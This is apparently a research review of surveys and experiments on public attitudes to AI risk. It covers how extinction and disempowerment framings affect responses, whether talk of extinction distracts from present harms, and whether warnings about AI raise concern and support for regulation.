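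In October 2025, the website Clearer Thinking had people rate 16 concerns about AI, including ceding more and more control to AI systems. Travis M.'s *What's scaring people about AI?* reports that misinformation, scams and authoritarian control were rated highest and that the rest had similar ratings. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the chance that AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population, which leaves out disempowerment without deaths on that scale.

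No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned members of the public to a question about extinction or one about permanent disempowerment alone. Such an experiment would be easy to run. One group could estimate the chance that AI kills everyone by 2100, a second the chance that humans survive but permanently lose control, and a third the chance of "extinction or permanent disempowerment". If the third group's answers matched the first group's, people would probably be reacting to the word "extinction" and ignoring the mention of disempowerment.

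### Question order and context

For the public, the closest evidence is about how earlier questions might affect answers to one about extinction. In early April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. But two earlier questions might have primed them. One was about AI overtaking human intelligence, and the other quoted an open letter that warned of "profound risks to society and humanity".

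After criticism on social media and in the press, YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens. YouGov dropped the question about intelligence and moved the one about the letter to the end. It first asked about the end of humanity from any cause, and listed AI alongside eight other possible causes, such as an asteroid impact. The 10% of respondents who thought it impossible for AI to end humanity skipped the question about concern. The share who were concerned was again 46%.

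This suggests that the first poll's figure didn't depend on its alarming introduction. But YouGov made all the changes at once, so some could have cancelled out. For instance, removing the letter might have lowered concern, while a list of ways for humanity to end might have raised it. The second poll also has a margin of error of about 3 points, so it could easily miss an effect as small as the one among AI researchers.

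AI ranked fifth for concern among the nine listed causes, behind nuclear weapons, world war, a pandemic and climate change. Ten percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about all nine, including an alien invasion. Part of the concern about AI may therefore come from people who worry about any disaster they are asked about.

In the second poll, YouGov randomly assigned people to one of three wordings of a different question, on whether to pause some AI development for six months. With no arguments given, 57% were in favour. Support was 61% when the question cited the open letter and its warning, and 60% when it also cited the letter's critics. YouGov concluded that wording had little effect. But if the three groups were equal in size, each had only about 333 people, and the confidence interval for the gap between 57% and 61% runs from about −4 to 12 points, so the study is too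 small to rule out a fairly large effect. In the first poll, taken soon after the letter came out, 69% supported a pause when asked the version that later got 61%. Timing, earlier questions or the different sample could explain that 8-point drop, which is larger than any gap between the three wordings.

Answer options can matter even more. The research organisation Rethink Priorities found in April 2023 that about 66% of US adults would call extinction from AI "not at all likely". In June it asked for a percentage chance by 2100 instead. The most common answer was around 1%, but the estimated median was 15% and the mean was 26%. The two surveys covered different periods, which may explain some of the contrast. Grace and colleagues cite a more extreme case from a study by Ezra Karger and others. College graduates who saw the odds of other rare events, such as death by lightning, and answered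 in the form "1 in X" gave estimates of existential risk from AI nearly a million times lower than other graduates did. AI Impacts says it knows of no replication of this result.

### Who disagrees with the extinction statement?

The June survey by Rethink Priorities also asked about the Center for AI Safety statement, which calls for making it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,407 people through Prolific and, after adjusting the results to match the US adult population, estimated that 59% agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. However, 68% worried about AI's negative effects at most "only a little bit" day to day.

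To find out why people disagreed with the CAIS statement, Rethink Priorities recruited another 1,101 people and analysed the written explanations of the 342 who disagreed. Its report, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, gives the share who mentioned each reason, and one person could mention several.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
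| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of such harm | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

Many objected more to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war than to the claim that AI is dangerous. One person wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad", and others thought climate change was more urgent. Younger people were more likely than older people to say that other problems matter more (43% vs. 28%). A statement about loss of control would probably meet the same objection if it kept the comparison.

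About 80 of the 1,101 people, or 7%, denied that AI would cause extinction. They might respond better to a different danger, and some of them mentioned other risks, such as governments using AI against their own people. So if the reasons people gave were the real ones, dropping "extinction" could win over at most roughly 7% of the sample. A statement about loss of control would also give people who believe that humans will always control AI a new reason to object. Just under 3% of the sample gave that belief as their reason even though the original statement never mentions control.

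These figures are rough because the sample wasn't weighted to represent the public and people often don't know why they hold an opinion. Rethink Priorities warns that the explanations may be rationalizations and recommends experiments that compare messages with and without the word "extinction".

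## Does talk of extinction reduce concern about present harms?

Reading about existential risk from AI doesn't seem to make people much less concerned about its present harms. The main evidence is a set of three experiments from 2024. The last and largest makes a big drop in concern unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one, and one result from the second suggested some distraction from present harms. The experiments covered only individual opinion, whereas many of those who warned of distraction also had regulators and research funders in mind.

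### Who made the claim?

The worry that talk of extinction reduces concern about present harms dates from 2016, according to Hoes and Gilardi. That year, Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo wrote in *Nature* about a blind spot in AI research. The worry became prominent in 2023, after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction. Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan responded within a day or so in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023). They asked why the statement singled out extinction when AI poses other serious risks to society, and argued that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. They wrote that if the signatories thought current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres.

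In an editorial that June, Nature's editors told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". The philosopher Huw Price quotes the editorial in *Big bang, low bar* (2024). The editors compared extinction talk to a magician's sleight of hand that draws attention away from the real issues. They also argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulating them.

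Alex Hanna, of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender made a similar argument in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They list harms such as wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft through management software. In their view, AI companies publish poor research that serves to "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". They cite the voluntary commitments that AI executives made to President Biden in summer 2023, which they call toothless, and urge regulators and the public not to be misled.

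*Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) collects reactions from several other critics, who worried about funding and laws. Mark Riedl argued that focusing on existential threats implies that other harms aren't happening or don't matter, and pointed out that research funding and attention are limited. Joanna Bryson suggested that the extinction statement was really meant to slow or misdirect the European Union's AI Act.

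Few critics explained how talk of extinction would distract people from present harms. Blake Richards and three co-authors did so briefly in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in Noema. They argued that institutions have limited attention and that people take cues from one another about what to attend to, so public debate tends to settle on one subject at a time. They feared that discussion of extinction by AI would crowd out problems such as climate change and pandemics, as well as AI's present harms.

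People still make this claim. In May 2026, Bender told the BBC that AI companies were in effect saying "look over here" to draw attention away from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

These critics were describing several kinds of distraction, and a survey experiment can test only some of them.

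| Whose attention? | What distraction would look like | Can a survey experiment detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| The public's | People care less about present harms after hearing about extinction | Yes |
| Legislators' and regulators' | Weaker rules on present harms than there would otherwise have been | Only if officials take part |
| Research funders' | Less money for work on present harms | No |
| The news media's | Fewer stories about present harms | No |

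### Early replies

Price drafted a reply with the historian Matthew Connelly within a month of the Nature editorial (Price and Connelly, *Nature and the Machines*, 2023). The later version relies on a rule of risk management: the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price illustrates how strict the rule is with commercial aviation, where about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year give a risk of roughly one in 10 million per flight. Price treats this as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk for a technology that could wipe out the species. Being 99.9% sure that AI won't cause extinction still leaves a risk 10,000 times that limit. On this view, those who want to dismiss the danger bear a much heavier burden of proof than those who want to investigate it.

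The rule doesn't settle whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms, because extinction could deserve a lot of attention and still take it away from something else. Price mostly asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk, since any system for governing AI will have to deal with both, and decisions made now may limit later options. Price accepts that time and money are finite, but thinks this is a reason to plan for the two together. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, also argued for discussing present harms alongside catastrophic ones.

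Sætra and Danaher reach a similar conclusion by comparing AI to a chemicals company. One executive warns about spills, which could happen any day, and another warns that the business model will fail in a low-carbon economy. A competent board would plan for both, in proportion to the size of each risk. Sætra and Danaher concede that if attention is scarce, it might be right to suppress some warnings in favour of others. They also doubt that every critic would join the conversation. Bender, for example, has said that people focused on existential risk are "not natural allies" of those working on present harms.

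None of these replies included data on whether attention to one danger was reducing attention to the other. The critics hadn't offered any either.

### Three experiments

Hoes and Gilardi tested the claim as it applies to the public, using the headline experiments described earlier. Participants read headlines about existential risks, immediate risks or AI's benefits, or read nothing. The researchers recruited participants for all three studies through Prolific, balanced the samples for ideology and gender, and let nobody take part in more than one study.

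| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date in 2024 | 1 February | 21 May | 13 June |
| Participants | 3,000 in the US | 1,500 in the US and 1,500 in the UK | 4,800 in the US |
| Main ratings | Capability | Likelihood and impact | Capability, likelihood and impact |
| Statements rated about each kind of outcome | One, chosen at random | One, chosen at random | All, in random order |

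The capability rating comes from the original question about what AI will or could cause. That question risked mixing up likelihood and impact, so the later studies measured those two separately. Study 3 partly replicated the first two studies and also addressed a puzzle they had raised about how far people treat the three ratings as different questions.

Hoes and Gilardi's existential category is broader than extinction. They describe this narrative as one where AI systems could elude human control, with unforeseen and potentially catastrophic consequences, so it combines the extinction and disempowerment framings. The experiments therefore can't show whether the word "extinction" has an effect of its own.

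Participants treated existential and immediate risks as separate subjects. Hoes and Gilardi checked this with a factor analysis, which finds answers that tend to rise and fall together. Ratings of existential risks formed one cluster and ratings of immediate risks another. If all the answers had reflected a single general feeling about AI, it would have made little sense to ask whether one worry displaces the other.

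In Study 3, participants rated immediate risks well above existential ones for both capability and likelihood, whichever headlines they had read. Bias, misinformation and job losses were among their greatest concerns. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says that respondents are "much more worried" about present risks. But the impact ratings were about the same for both kinds of risk, so the greater worry about present harms comes from how probable people think they are. Taken literally, the impact ratings mean that people thought a global catastrophe would be about as significant as biased decisions or lost jobs. They may have found a catastrophe hard to imagine, or they may have given high ratings to everything, in which case a scale that stops at 10 would hide the difference.

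### What did the existential headlines change?

The table shows the effects Hoes and Gilardi report for people who read the existential headlines. A negative number for immediate risks would suggest that the headlines distracted readers from those risks.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect | p-value | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Existential risks** | | | | | |
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
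| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | below 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| **Immediate risks** | | | | | |
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
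| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | below 0.005 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The first three rows show that the headlines made readers more inclined to think AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Two of the three estimates remain statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Without this effect, the experiment would be a poor test of whether concern about catastrophe distracts people from present harms.

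Six of the seven estimates for immediate risks are positive, the opposite of what the distraction hypothesis predicts. Only one of the six, from Study 1, is still significant after correction. The six also aren't independent, since several come from the same study.

The exception is the impact rating in Study 2. After reading headlines about existential risks, people rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, the largest effect in the table in either direction. The adjusted p-value of 0.051 is just above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the result doesn't show that there was no effect. People in the same study also rated immediate harms as 0.36 points more likely, though the evidence for that increase is weaker.

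Hoes and Gilardi looked for the drop again three weeks later with a larger sample, but the estimate in Study 3 was slightly positive. They report no consistent evidence of systematic distraction, which is a fair summary and a weaker claim than their title, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Hoes also qualifies the claim in the University of Zurich announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

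### How big a drop do the results rule out?

Hoes and Gilardi's main text gives no confidence interval for the impact estimate in Study 3, but the effect and its p-value are enough to reconstruct one. A two-sided p-value of 0.45 means that the estimate lies about 0.755 standard errors from zero, so:

standard error ≈ 0.11 / 0.755 ≈ 0.146

95% confidence interval ≈ 0.11 ± 1.96 × 0.146, or about −0.18 to 0.40

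The same method gives ranges of about −0.18 to 0.32 for likelihood and −0.11 to 0.39 for capability on the ten-point scale. Study 3 is therefore hard to reconcile with a drop of more than about 0.2 points on any of these ratings, let alone a drop of 0.42.

A drop of 0.18 points, or 2% of the distance from 1 to 10, is still possible. The average would fall by that much if 9% of readers each lowered their rating by two points and nobody else changed theirs. Ideally, researchers judge in advance what is the smallest effect that would matter, then test whether the data exclude it. The article doesn't specify a smallest effect, so it gives no threshold for judging whether a drop of 0.18 matters.

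The headlines' small effect also limits how much distraction anyone could have expected. They raised the perceived capability of AI to cause existential harm by only 0.31 points on the ten-point scale. Many people would call it serious distraction if each extra point of existential concern removed a third of a point of concern about present harms. Even at that rate, concern about present harms would drop by only about 0.1 points here, well within the interval for impact. A study with the same design would need around 80,000 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop that small.

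The capability ratings on the five-point scale are stronger evidence against distraction, because the intervals for immediate risks in Studies 1 and 3 exclude any decrease. The interval lies entirely above 0.05 in Study 1 and runs from about 0.02 to 0.22 before correction in Study 3.

The results for impact are less clear. The precision-weighted average of Studies 2 and 3 is a change of about −0.15 points, with an interval from roughly −0.35 to 0.06. Hoes and Gilardi round the p-value in Study 2 to 0.00, so the true average could be somewhat lower. On this estimate, the best single guess is that existential headlines make present harms seem very slightly less serious. However, the −0.42 stands out partly because it is the most extreme of many results, and such results tend to overstate the true effect.

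If the true effect were the same in both studies, a gap this large between their results would also occur only about 1% of the time. Half the participants in Study 2 were British, while everyone in Study 3 was American, so the headlines may have affected people in the two countries differently.

Another possibility is a contrast effect, in which a biased hiring system seems less serious to someone who has just read about the end of humanity. Everyone in Study 3 rated every existential and immediate statement, including the control group, who had read no headlines. The control group therefore had more catastrophes in mind than the one in Study 2, where each person rated one existential statement. That could have hidden a contrast effect in Study 3. This is speculation, but researchers could check the first explanation by analysing the British and American participants in Study 2 separately,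 using the data and code that Hoes and Gilardi have put in a public archive, and could test the second by asking one group about present harms before mentioning any catastrophe.

### Petitions, policies and the reverse effect

A person who spends an evening reading about rogue AI can't spend that evening reading about biased hiring, but can still give both risks the highest rating on a survey. Rankings are closer to the critics' concern about attention, since one risk can only move up if another moves down. Hoes and Gilardi had participants rank outcomes by impact and, in Study 2, by likelihood, but their main text doesn't report how the headlines changed the rankings.

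It also gives no results for several outcomes closer to political action, including the petition for responsible AI development and, in Study 2, support for AI governance and policies. It doesn't report how important people thought other societal issues were, which is relevant to Richards and his co-authors' fear that AI would draw attention away from climate change. So the published evidence against distraction covers what people believe about AI's harms but not what they want done about them. Someone could still think that AI will destroy jobs but decide that preventing extinction is the only cause worth their time.

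Even the petition results are limited evidence, because "responsible AI development" can mean protection from either kind of risk. A better test would offer people two petitions, one on extinction and one on a present harm, and let them sign only one. Researchers could also ask people to divide a donation between two charities.

The main text also doesn't report the reverse effect, whether headlines about immediate risks lower concern about existential ones. The two effects could differ. Most people can picture losing a job or being fooled by a fake video, and may stay worried about those things whatever else they read. Concern about extinction starts lower, at least when people rate how likely it is, and could be easier to reduce, or harder, because people who already think extinction unlikely have less concern to lose. The study included a group who read only about immediate risks, so the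 archived data should contain the answer.

### Do worries about AI reinforce one another?

According to the distraction hypothesis, worries about AI are what economists call substitutes, like butter and margarine, so worrying more about extinction makes people worry less about present harms. Some opponents of the hypothesis argue that these worries are complements, like printers and ink, so worrying more about one makes people worry more about the other.

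The capability ratings support the complements view. Existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, and they also raised ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm. The second increase was 64% as large as the first in Study 1 and 45% to 48% as large in Study 3. These percentages are rough because each is a ratio of two uncertain estimates. An obvious explanation is that people who read that AI might destroy civilisation conclude that it is powerful, and so presumably also able to replace office workers and produce convincing fake videos.

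But people who read about extinction may become more convinced that AI can also cause present harms and still worry only about extinction. The impact ratings come closer to measuring how much people care about each harm, and the evidence from them is mixed.

A second argument that the two concerns are complements is about policy. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, argue that warnings about existential risk strengthen the case for regulating AI now, and that rules against current harms may also reduce the chance of a catastrophe. In earlier work cited by Sætra and Danaher, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas suggest that the two camps could cooperate on matters such as audits of algorithms and bans on some military uses. But their priorities overlap only partly. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing biased and toxic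 material from training data, which someone worried about discrimination might put first, while someone worried about extinction might think it does nothing to prevent extinction.

When Hoes and Gilardi's paper came out, Narayanan, who co-wrote the 2023 response to the extinction statement, wrote that he had been wrong to argue that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. He said he had dropped the argument more than a year earlier for other reasons. He distinguished the effect on individual opinion from the effect on the advocacy groups that influence policy, and thought neither worry had proved correct. He gave the example of Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. In his view, the AI safety and AI ethics camps had often benefited from each other's efforts since then, even though they were unwilling to work together.

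### Competition for news space, legislators' time and research money

Talk of extinction could displace present harms from newspaper front pages and legislative hearings, both of which are limited, even if no citizen became less worried about those harms. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments can't detect this because they measured the opinions of people who had no control over front pages or hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, counts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but treats the effects on agenda-setting, funding and regulatory attention as open. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

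Swoboda and colleagues examine the institutional claim most closely. They reconstruct it as an argument that existential risk discourse has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- It lets technology executives dominate the policy debate and argue for self-regulation.
- It helps companies frame public discussion around future risks.
- It leads politicians to focus their legislation on future AI.

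Another premise is that these effects distract from present harms. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it is happening, whether talk of existential risk is causing it, and whether it would distract anyone.

Swoboda and colleagues accept that funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the alarm. They argue that executives were prominent because they already had power and money, and point out that many academics also signed the extinction statement. They find limited evidence that companies steered discussion towards the future, and note that doing so would be risky because frightening the public could easily lead to more regulation.

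Swoboda and colleagues draw their evidence on legislation mainly from the United States. Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job displacement. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content, and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. The UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit emphasised existential risk, but Swoboda and colleagues consider that natural for an international meeting, much as a climate summit focuses on global warming rather than local air pollution. They also cite a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, which found that search interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown while existential risk was in the news, and that AI ethics organisations were still receiving grants.

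The paper concludes that the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms is largely unsupported, though it allows that some distraction may occur. Its evidence shows that politicians and funders didn't abandon present harms, but not that those harms received as much attention as they would have without the extinction debate. Interest in nearly everything to do with AI grew after ChatGPT's release, so work on bias could have gained money and attention while still getting less than it would have otherwise. Newsom's veto shows that a bill about catastrophic risk could fail, but legislators had already spent months debating it, and nobody knows what they would have done with that time. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, so the paper isn't a neutral verdict on the critics.

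The critics' causal claims have the same weakness. Hanna and Bender's Scientific American article gives examples of companies talking about extinction and of present harms that need regulation, but it doesn't show that the talk of extinction delayed action on those harms.

Some of these claims could be tested. Researchers could randomly assign legislative offices to receive a briefing on extinction, a briefing on present harms or neither, and then count the AI bills of each kind that the legislators sponsor. They could also compare news coverage of biased algorithms in the weeks before and after a major extinction warning, using newspapers that gave the warning little space as a comparison group. Effects on research funding would be harder to study. Some donors fund AI research only because they fear extinction, and if they would never have funded work on bias, their grants take no money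 from it. But when a government agency has a fixed budget for AI, a grant for one kind of research leaves less for the other.

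## Do warnings about AI raise concern and support for regulation?

Warnings about AI usually make people somewhat more worried. Some also increase support for regulation, though generally by less. Randomized experiments have found both effects for warnings about catastrophe and for warnings about more immediate harms. Studies without a control group tend to report bigger changes, partly because their results combine the effect of the warning with any effect of answering the same question twice.

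### Fear, hope and a federal regulator

Johanna Roniger's master's dissertation at the University of Oxford is the most direct test of warnings about existential risk. Roniger randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to one of three articles or to a control group. All three articles explained that future AI systems could cause a catastrophe if people misuse them or lose control of them. The fear version covered only the dangers, the hope version emphasized promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed version moved from fear to hope.

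The fear article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. On a scale from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high), 9% of the fear article's readers rated the existential risk a 7, compared with 2% of the control group. The share who rated it a 1 was a third of the control group's.

Roniger also asked about support for a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the US Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Readers of all three articles supported it more than the control group did. Support was highest after the hope article, but the differences between the three articles weren't significant, so the study doesn't show that hope works better than fear. The fear article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause on some AI development. Readers of the fear and hope articles were also slightly more likely than the control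 group to say they would look up more information or start a conversation about AI risk.

To find out why, Roniger asked readers what they had felt. Those who felt more afraid were more supportive of both the agency and the pause, while those who felt more hopeful were less supportive of the pause. The hope article caused less fear, but it seems to have made up for this by convincing readers that regulation would work. Readers also found it more credible. But because Roniger randomly assigned the articles and not the feelings, the experiment is much better evidence that the articles changed opinions than that fear was the reason.

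The experiment also used only one article for each tone. A commenter from the Existential Risk Observatory pointed out that some other difference between the articles might explain the results. Roniger urges caution too, having tested too many things without firm hypotheses and struggled to choose the right statistical analysis.

Shorter messages have less effect. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, some people read a single sentence saying that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". Of these, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of those who read no such sentence and 59% of those who read that AI could solve many of the world's problems. Adding pictures of menacing film robots made no difference.

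### Warnings about present harms

A US experiment in May 2024 used mock news articles of about 400 words on AI's effects on everyday life. The negative article warned of increased surveillance and of students who never learn to write, among other harms. Its readers rated AI's likely effects on jobs, health care, education and other areas 0.8 points lower on a seven-point scale than a control group that read only a definition of AI. Their support for developing AI further was 0.67 points lower, but they rated federal regulation only 0.21 points more important. A positive article made readers more optimistic without reducing their support for regulation.

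These differences may not be entirely due to the articles. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but they couldn't screen the control group this way because it had no article to read. The control group ended up with 1,330 people and the article groups with 829 and 877. If impatient people have different views about AI, removing them only from the article groups would bias the comparison.

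A warning about electricity use produced a similar pattern. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly assigned 2,142 US adults to positive or negative texts about AI and the environment, or to no text. The negative texts explained that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity each year as Ireland does. The table shows how participants who read the negative texts differed from the control group on scales from −100 to 100.

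| Question | Difference from control group |
|---|---|
| Will AI be good or bad for the environment? | −29.4 |
| Will AI be good or bad for humanity? | −10.5 |
| Should AI companies face stricter environmental regulation? | +5.4 |

The effect on beliefs about the environment was more than five times as large as the effect on support for regulation. One reason may be that readers could answer the environment question almost directly from the text, but had to draw their own conclusion about regulation. Many people also already supported stricter rules, as shown by the control group's average of 42 on that scale.

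The evidence that support for regulation increased is fairly weak. Brodeur and colleagues predicted an increase in advance, so they used a one-sided test (p = 0.027), which counts only an increase as evidence. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.054 and a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.1 to 11 points. Even the one-sided result wouldn't be statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction for their ten main hypotheses.

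The drop in expectations for humanity is more surprising, because the texts were only about energy and emissions. It suggests that a warning about a present harm can make people more pessimistic about AI in general. But the question didn't mention extinction, so readers may have been thinking of climate change.

### Warnings about jobs

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on job losses, with 11,418 participants in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Participants read a statement by a fictitious politician or, in the control group, no statement. In the pessimistic version, the politician warned that AI and automation would destroy jobs and worsen working conditions, and promised to protect workers. In the control group, 64% thought politicians should intervene on AI and automation. The pessimistic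 statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and a balanced statement raised it by 4 points, while an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6 points.

Participants had to answer questions about the statement correctly before continuing, and could reread it. Few people study a politician's speech that closely, so the same words might have less effect in a campaign. The promise to protect workers also makes the result harder to interpret. Some participants may have wanted politicians to intervene because they had just read about one with a plan, rather than because the warning worried them.

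The optimistic and balanced statements each reduced the share of people who said they would sign a petition about AI on Change.org by 3 to 3.5 percentage points, but the pessimistic statement had no significant effect. The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, is therefore too broad. When Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they found no remaining differences in demand for intervention. If the four groups were about equal in size, the margin of error for a difference between two of them was around 5 percentage points, so the follow-up could easily have missed an effect that had shrunk by half.

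A warning about jobs had less effect in a March 2024 experiment by political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang. They told three randomly assigned groups that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060, with a different year for each group. A control group got no date. Across 2,440 US adults, the forecasts slightly increased worry about unemployment but didn't meaningfully change support for retraining or a universal basic income, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). The headline overstates the result, because the study measured how much a forecast changed people's worry, not how worried they were.

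A nearer date didn't make the warning more effective. Of the three forecasts, only the one for 2060 significantly raised worry about job loss, and Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found it more believable. This is some evidence against the idea that present-harm framings work because the harm is close in time. The evidence is indirect, though, because all three forecasts described the same future event, while a typical present-harm message describes harm that has already happened to someone.

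In three experiments described in *No Rage Against Machines* (Berkman Klein Center, 2019), Zhang found that making people more aware of workplace automation didn't increase their support for policies to prepare workers for it.

These results can be reconciled with those of Battiston and colleagues, who got their clearest effect on a general question about whether politicians should intervene. Their effects were smaller and less consistent on questions about particular policies, which is what Menon and Zhang asked about. Battiston and colleagues also had a sample more than four times as large, so they could detect effects that Menon and Zhang would probably have missed.

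Bottan and Preuss (2026) registered a trial in June 2026, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, that should provide more evidence on jobs. They plan to show 1,500 participants one of three videos: one about technology replacing workers, one about technology making workers more productive, or, for the control group, one on an unrelated topic in economics. The outcomes include an index of support for regulating AI, but the registry lists no results yet.

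### Before-and-after tests

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes readers' opinions. To check that a single reading session could change opinions at all, they also gave some participants a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major harms from AI. The 97 people in the final sample became much more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing can make AI safe. But their expectations about AI replacing workers barely changed, and the results on loss of control were inconclusive.

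The result for safety testing is less certain than the one for society because Hou and colleagues asked about society in the same words before and after the reading, but changed the questions about safety testing. If the later questions tended to produce gloomier answers, confidence would have appeared to fall whatever people had read. Four other groups answered the same questions after reading neutral articles about AI, and their answers could be used to check this. Hou and colleagues compared the Doomsday readers' later answers only with those readers' earlier ones.

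In 2024, AI Impacts asked about 570 members of the American public for their p(doom) before and after they read one of eleven arguments. In the main round of 500 people, mean p(doom) rose by about 1.3 percentage points from 24%, according to AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. About 20% of participants (roughly 100 people) raised their estimate, 15% (roughly 75) lowered it and 65% gave the same answer. If each person who changed their answer had been equally likely to raise or lower it, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time.

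One of the eleven arguments was a decoy. AI Impacts introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it argued only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. It ranked third from last at raising p(doom), ahead of two real arguments, and participants rated it the third most compelling. With about 45 people per argument, the exact ranking means little. But if a paragraph about music does about as well as an argument about extinction, some of the change in participants' answers has nothing to do with the content of the warning.

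Counterarguments reversed the result. In an earlier round, AI Impacts listed objections under each argument, and 21 people lowered their p(doom), 7 raised it and 12 didn't change it. The group was small, but real-world warnings also tend to meet objections, which most experiments leave out.

The answer format also affected people's estimates. People who answered with a slider changed their estimates more often, in both directions, than people who typed a number or chose a range. AI Impacts thinks this is because it's hard to hit the same point on a slider twice. People who chose a range also gave much lower estimates before reading anything, perhaps because options such as "<1%" made low answers seem more acceptable.

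The Existential Risk Observatory tested real news articles and videos about existential risk. In its first study, 500 Americans and Dutch people each read or watched one of ten items. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos raised it 4.8 points more than articles did. In the second study, in April 2023, the group showed each of seven items to 50 Americans and found that every item raised the average extinction estimate, by about 4 to 11 points, and average concern, by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The extinction estimate rose most among people who read a Time article in which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called for AI development to be shut down.

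Noah Wilson, who campaigns for public awareness of AI risk, gave 100 people one of four short texts about catastrophic risk and asked afterwards whether it had changed their views. Wilson did not survey them beforehand. Twenty of the 100 were friends and family, and the rest came from Prolific. After about three minutes of reading, 79% said they were more concerned and about 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation.

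Wilson concludes that the texts had a moderate impact on concern, citing an effect size of 0.228. But that statistic, Cohen's f, measures how much the four groups differed from one another, not how much reading a text changed concern compared with not reading one. The differences between the texts also weren't statistically significant. A story about humans gradually losing control of AI raised concern most and an explanation of how AI pursues its goals too literally raised it least, but with about 25 readers per text, that ordering could easily be due to chance.

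The audience at the Harvard event in March 2026 had a much longer exposure. Soares spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Yudkowsky, and he also co-wrote the study, so he was helping to measure how persuasive his own talk had been. Kestin and Soares report that the average p(doom) among the 89 people who completed both surveys rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, with 29 people raising their estimate and 6 lowering it. Because 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, that share had little room to rise, but the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%.

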